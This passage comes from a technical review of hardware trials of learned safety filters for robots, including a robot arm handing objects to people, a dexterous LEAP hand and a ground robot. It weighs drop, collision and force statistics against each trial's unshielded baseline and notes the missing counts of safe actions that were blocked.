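Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy cap keeps the force below the limit, but this assumes the hand yields far enough. If the gripper loses 0.30 J while the hand yields by 6 mm, the average force is already 50 N, and a stiffer contact produces more. The cap also does not cover an arm whose motors keep pushing after contact.

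In 360 handovers with 12 participants, five objects and two hand positions, the measured force stayed below 10 N, and in 95% of trials it stayed below 7 N. If the trials were independent, 360 handovers without a force above 10 N would limit the rate of such forces to 0.8%. But people hold their hands differently, and the forces varied noticeably between participants. Since only 12 people were tested, up to 22% of people could still experience a force above 10 N.

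The trial does not show what the shield contributed, because Mulkana and colleagues report neither how often it scaled a command nor any handovers without it. In simulation, the policy alone produced a median peak force below 10 N and exceeded 50 N in only 0.2% of episodes. The hardware forces could therefore have been just as low without the shield.

How often transferred shields block safe actions is equally uncertain. In 30 separate reaching trials on the robot, half ended more than 1 cm from the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between simulator and robot and partly to the shield, which they believe suppresses small corrections near the target. But the shield changes only commands above 0.80 m/s, so it seems unlikely to affect small corrections. The filter that smooths commands before they reach the shield may better explain the misses, and repeating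 the 30 trials without the shield would have tested this.

### Thousands of goals with a robot hand

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contains the most informative hardware comparison. A LEAP hand with 16 joints had to turn and shift an object into a series of positions without dropping it. The researchers trained the policy and the safety filter in simulation and did not train either further on the robot. They ran the same goal sequences with and without the filter, using four objects and six wrist orientations. The hand attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours.

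The filter is a second network that adds a correction $\delta$ to every command. During training, it earns

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

for each step in which the object stays in the hand, and nothing more after a drop. A larger $w$ makes corrections more expensive, so the engineer can choose at run time how strongly the filter intervenes. It has no threshold, no winning region and no guarantee, so it is a shield only in a loose sense. Since it changes nearly every command slightly, its intervention rate would be close to 100% and tell the reader nothing. Chuang and colleagues report the size of the correction instead, which was between 6.6 and 15.4% of the largest permitted command.

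| Object tracking | Drops in 1,200 goals: no filter | Drops in 1,200 goals: filter | Goals reached: no filter | Goals reached: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 16 | 4 | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Wrist camera | 88 | 46 | 71.8% | 66.7% |

With motion capture, the hand dropped objects 16 times without the filter and 4 times with it, a difference that would occur only about 1% of the time if the filter had no effect. The hand also reached 44 fewer goals with the filter, or 3.7 fewer per drop prevented. With the wrist camera, it reached 1.5 fewer goals per drop prevented. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the object being held. The camera results varied by object. Drops of the knife fell from 22 to 4, but drops of the wineglass fell only from 51 to 40, which could be chance. The camera system sometimes misjudged the wineglass's position by far more than it did in simulation,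 and the filter can't correct the grip when it receives the wrong position.

The size of a filter's changes to commands is a poor predictor of how much it reduces task success. In a simulated comparison with the rubber duck, this filter changed commands by 15.3% and lowered the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, while a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability changed them by 10.8% and lowered the success rate by 4.7 points.

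The filter hindered the hand in tasks that differed from its training. When the hand picked up the duck and set it upright on a table, it succeeded in seven of ten trials without the filter and three of ten with it, even though the researchers had chosen a setting with weaker corrections. When the arm swung the hand, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it, but in three of ten trials with a lightbulb held high above the palm, the filter stopped the bulb from turning. Both results suggest that the filter blocked safe actions, but each condition had only ten trials, and Chuang and colleagues did not test which corrections were necessary.

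### Hardware trials side by side

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also compares shielded and unshielded runs on a ground robot. The robot moved at constant speed through ten random arrangements of obstacles. It completed all ten with either of two filters trained only on synthetic data. Without a filter, the same planner completed at most four, and the best unfiltered planner completed seven. The difference between seven and ten could easily be chance. The filter's safety value occasionally became slightly negative without a collision, because the researchers had enlarged the obstacles in the model. Counting those moments as violations would confuse the shield's internal boundary with the real requirement.

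The table lists these trials alongside two earlier ones, Nguyen and colleagues' quadruped trials and Mao and colleagues' Real-DRL training runs.

| Trial | Robot | Shield model | Trials with shield | Violations with shield | Interventions | Without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | Stretch 2 | Rules on laser distances | 18 episodes | 0 collisions | Active in 7.8% of steps | 5 collisions in 18 |
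| Mulkana and colleagues | UR3e arm | Limit on kinetic energy | 360 handovers | 0 above 50 N | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chuang and colleagues, motion capture | LEAP hand | Network trained in simulation | 1,200 goals | 4 drops | Mean size 8.5–15.4% | 16 drops in 1,200 |
| Chuang and colleagues, wrist camera | LEAP hand | Network trained in simulation | 1,200 goals | 46 drops | Mean size 6.6–13.1% | 88 drops in 1,200 |
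| *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* | Ground robot | Learned reachability value | 10 per filter | 0 failed runs | Not given with the results | At least 6 failed runs in 10 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, tugging | Ghost S40 | Simulated run against an adversary | 10 runs | 3 falls | 17% of steps | 10 falls in 10 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, terrain | Ghost S40 | Simulated run against an adversary | 10 runs | 0 falls | 19% of steps | 5 falls in 10 |
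| Mao and colleagues | Unitree A1 | Equations of motion | 20 episodes | None reported | Not reported | Unsafe, no count |

Each row can be compared only with its own baseline, because drops, falls and collisions are different events and the test conditions also differed. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately pulled their robot over, while the Stretch drove through a quiet room.

Many other demonstrations provide no figures. *FAITH* (2026), which tested a learned filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid, states that its hardware demonstrations are qualitative and include no safety statistics. Even the trials with complete rows do not appear to count the blocked actions that would have been safe, so nobody can calculate their over-blocking rates. Researchers could get this count fairly easily for the Stretch by having it carry out a random sample of its rejected commands against padded walls at a quarter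 of a metre per second.
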